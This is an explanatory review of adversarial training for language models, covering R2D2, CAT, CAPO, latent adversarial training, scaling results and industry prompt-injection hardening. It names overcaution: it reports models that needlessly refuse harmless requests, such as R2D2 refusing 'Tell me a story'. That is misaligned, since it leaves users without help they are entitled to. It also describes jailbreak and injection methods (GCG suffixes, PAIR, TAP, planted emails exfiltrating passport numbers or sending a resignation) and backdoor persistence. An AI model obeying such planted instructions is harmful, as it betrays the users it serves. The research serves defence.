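The results come from several papers with different training settings, so small differences mean little. Still, the two methods that gave more weight to images near the boundary had lower clean and robust accuracy than PGD training with averaged weights. MMA, which chooses a budget for each image, had the highest clean accuracy but lost more than 12 points of robust accuracy. The 2026 method was the most robust, but its clean accuracy was 0.7 points below PGD training with averaged weights and far below the 94.9% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reached in the curvature experiments.

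## Adversarial training of language models

An attacker targeting a language model chooses words instead of pixel values. The developer can still find inputs that the model handles badly and train on them. But even a small edit can change the meaning of a text, and there is often no label to copy from a nearby example.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so an attacker can't take small steps along a gradient as PGD does, and has to insert, replace or append whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to append ten of them.

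Text also lacks a distance measure that separates edits that preserve meaning from edits that change it. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while rewriting every sentence of the request may leave its meaning unchanged. Researchers therefore often limit where the attacker may write, such as to a fixed-length suffix, or set no limit at all.

The correct output is a behaviour that depends on the type of attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main types. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its safety rules, and the model should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for a user. The model should ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task.

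### Training on attack prompts

The most direct method is to collect prompts that make the model misbehave, pair each with a good response, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The prompts can come from human testers, known as red-teamers, or from an automated search. Prompts collected only once target the weights the model had before fine-tuning, and a stored set of adversarial images has the same weakness.

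Mazeika and colleagues (2024) introduced R2D2, which updates its attacks during training using GCG, an automated search for a prompt suffix that makes a harmful reply more likely. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) call R2D2 the first adversarial training algorithm to improve a language model's robustness to various attacks. They calculate that each adversarial example takes 2,570 passes through the model, and that one update of the weights takes about 26 minutes on a single high-end processor.

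Let x be a harmful request, y a safe reply and ŷ a harmful one, and let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to x. For a request under attack, x + δ, R2D2 minimises

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′),

where x′ is an ordinary request and y′ a helpful reply to it. The first term makes the safe reply more likely, and the second makes the harmful one less likely. Mazeika and colleagues needed the third term because without it the model could learn to refuse everything.

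### Perturbing the token vectors

A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers called its embedding. These vectors can change gradually, so an attacker with access to them can use gradient steps again. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, CAT, keeps the three terms above but lets δ move each token's vector by up to ε in L2 norm. It uses ten gradient steps to find the δ that makes the harmful reply most likely. An attack takes 20 passes instead of 2,570, and a weight update takes 3.2 seconds.

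Most of the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any text, so no user could type these attacks. Training on them is useful only if the robustness carries over to real prompts.

A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the trained model with the original model f₀ by computing

h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)],

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². (The printed objective has an extra minus sign, which would push h away from its target.) With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The trained model under attack should then favour the safe reply over the harmful one by e², or about 7.4, times as much as the original model did without an attack. Going beyond the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

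The table shows how often three text attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests, and how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered. AutoDAN and PAIR write jailbreaks in ordinary language.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
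| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

Robustness carried over to text attacks, but unevenly. On Mistral, CAT cut AutoDAN's success rate to zero but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. The perturbations were essential, because without them CAPO changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40. Training also lowered answer quality even where the models kept answering. Mistral's score on MT-Bench fell from 6.74 to 5.81 out of 10.

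### Perturbing deeper layers

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the perturbation further inside the model. They suspect that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Later layers represent more abstract features than the token embeddings do, so an attack there might reactivate the suppressed abilities more directly and let training remove them.

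Let a(x) be the vectors that the lower layers compute from a prompt and b the rest of the model. The attack chooses δ to minimise ℓ(b(a(x) + δ), ŷ), the loss on the harmful reply. Training then changes the weights to minimise

ℓ(b(a(x) + δ), y),

the loss on the safe one. Both losses use the same perturbation, which PGD keeps within an L2 limit. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit.

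Their main experiment with Llama-3-8B compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that perturbed both the embeddings and the deeper layers.

| | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
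| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Training with the perturbations took nine times as much compute as ordinary refusal training. In a similar experiment on Llama-2, R2D2 used more than 700 times as much compute as the perturbation method. The table doesn't show how much the deeper layers contributed, because the Llama-3 model was trained on both kinds of perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the trained model by hand.

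They also used the method to weaken backdoors, which are harmful behaviours set off by a hidden trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write prompts that contain it, but perturbing the model's internal vectors can produce the behaviour without it. Hubinger and colleagues had found that adversarial training on prompts could even strengthen a backdoor.

### What followed

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, that combines the two approaches by adding some token attacks to embedding attacks. MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT. The paper also cites theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues suggesting that the suffix length a model can withstand grows with the square of the suffix length used in training. Doubling the training length would therefore quadruple the length the model can withstand.

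*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain why training on inputs that no real prompt could produce protects against real attacks. It studies a simplified attention model that receives worked examples in its prompt and answers a new question of the same kind. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples, while the later attack alters the last few examples directly. The analysis shows how training on perturbed embeddings can protect against attacks on the input. However, the embedding in this model is only a linear map, whereas real prompts consist of discrete tokens and real models have many nonlinear layers.

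Cost is still a concern. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to make adversarial training cheaper again.

### Does a larger language model help?

Image classifiers often needed more parameters to become robust. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They turned models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into text classifiers, so every input had a clear correct label. The main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to the end of each text.

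Without adversarial training, larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the task of saying which of two words is longer, size made no clear difference.

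*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) likewise found that size didn't predict robustness among seven chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models' ranking also depended on the method for judging whether an attack had succeeded.

Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

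Larger models reached a given robustness in fewer rounds, but they needed more computation overall because each round took more. They kept any advantage they started with but didn't extend it. In the image experiments, by contrast, the smallest networks collapsed to giving the same answer for every input. The difference may be partly because the language models had already learned from a large body of text. Most of the tasks were also fairly easy, and the attacker could only add a short suffix.

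Model size mattered more when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones kept less. No model reliably withstood tokens inserted at the beginning. Image models similarly fail on changes outside the perturbation budget used in training.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. For a model of fixed size, when the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needs more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The attacker therefore has the advantage at every size they tested. This advantage shrinks as models grow, and they suggest that it might eventually reverse, but only if the trend continues well beyond their experiments.

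### Protecting agents from planted instructions

Shi and colleagues give the most detailed account of adversarial training in a deployed model. In their tests, Gemini reads an email or document for a user during a conversation that also contains private information, such as a passport number. The attacker plants an instruction for the model to send them that information.

When developing Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind fine-tuned the model on conversations containing prompt injections. To make these examples, researchers generated varied conversations, used automated attacks to find injections that worked, and added them to the conversations. They then produced responses that did what the user had asked and ignored the injection, and used these as the correct labels.

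The table compares how often three automated attacks obtained a passport number from the old and new models. Each attack adapted to its target model. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
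| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points. Protection against random tokens carried over to the calendar tool, but protection against TAP hardly did. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the benefit of training, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. Because the models differ in general ability, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

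Testing only with old attacks would have been misleading, just as it is misleading to test an image network only on adversarial examples made for another network. On 1,799 prompts with injections made against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

A warning in the prompt defended against TAP, the strongest calendar attack, better than adversarial training did. The warning, placed after the untrusted text, told the model not to reveal private information, and it reduced TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. But such a warning can also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

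### Automated attackers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack a web-browsing agent, with rewards for successful attacks. The attacker can try each injection in a simulation and revise it after seeing how the agent responds. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still work. The post gives no success rates before or after training, and OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

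A later attacker, GPT-Red, broke nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI used its injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several exchanges and limited in its use of images, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so models trained against it may remain vulnerable to those kinds of attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more training of this kind. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding its models for resisting injections planted in simulated web pages. The table gives attack success rates for successive models.

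| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | 3.77% (predecessor of GPT-6 Astra) | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic's browser test, without other safeguards | 13.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Claude Opus 5) |

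The two rows from Gray Swan, an outside security firm, may not use the same set of attacks. The figures show that newer models resist injections much better, but the models compared in each row also differed in other parts of their training, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from adversarial training.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests give better evidence that robustness extends to new attacks. They include attackers that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data, and GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models against these. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set come from such an attacker.

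Attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts and what the agent is doing. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the rate to 78.6%. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, 16 attempts would have been enough to reach 95%, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others.

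The Decoder reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, it would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. An attacker can also keep looking for a scenario the tests didn't include.

### Needless refusals

A language model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, just as an image classifier that always answers "ship" can't be fooled into changing its answer. Needless refusals by a language model correspond to a classifier's loss of accuracy on clean images, and ordinary benchmarks can miss them.

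The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly better than a comparable model without adversarial training. But MMLU is normally run without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. When Xhonneux and colleagues sent the model 40 harmless requests with the template, it answered only 42.5%. It had partly learned to recognise a style of writing instead of harm. It refused "Tell me a story", apparently because many harmful requests in its training data were also blunt commands, but answered some requests phrased in other ways, including harmful ones.

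CAT reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. With the chat template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and a CAT model from the same family refused 217, while the original model refused none. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 model did better on harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, answering 99.8%. During training, they penalised changes to its replies in ordinary conversations.

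Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5. They cite the model's high score on a public leaderboard, but the leaderboard doesn't compare the same model with and without the training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic reports that in tests of cybersecurity-related coding, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In conversation tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Neither result can be attributed to adversarial training alone, since many parts of training affect when a model refuses.
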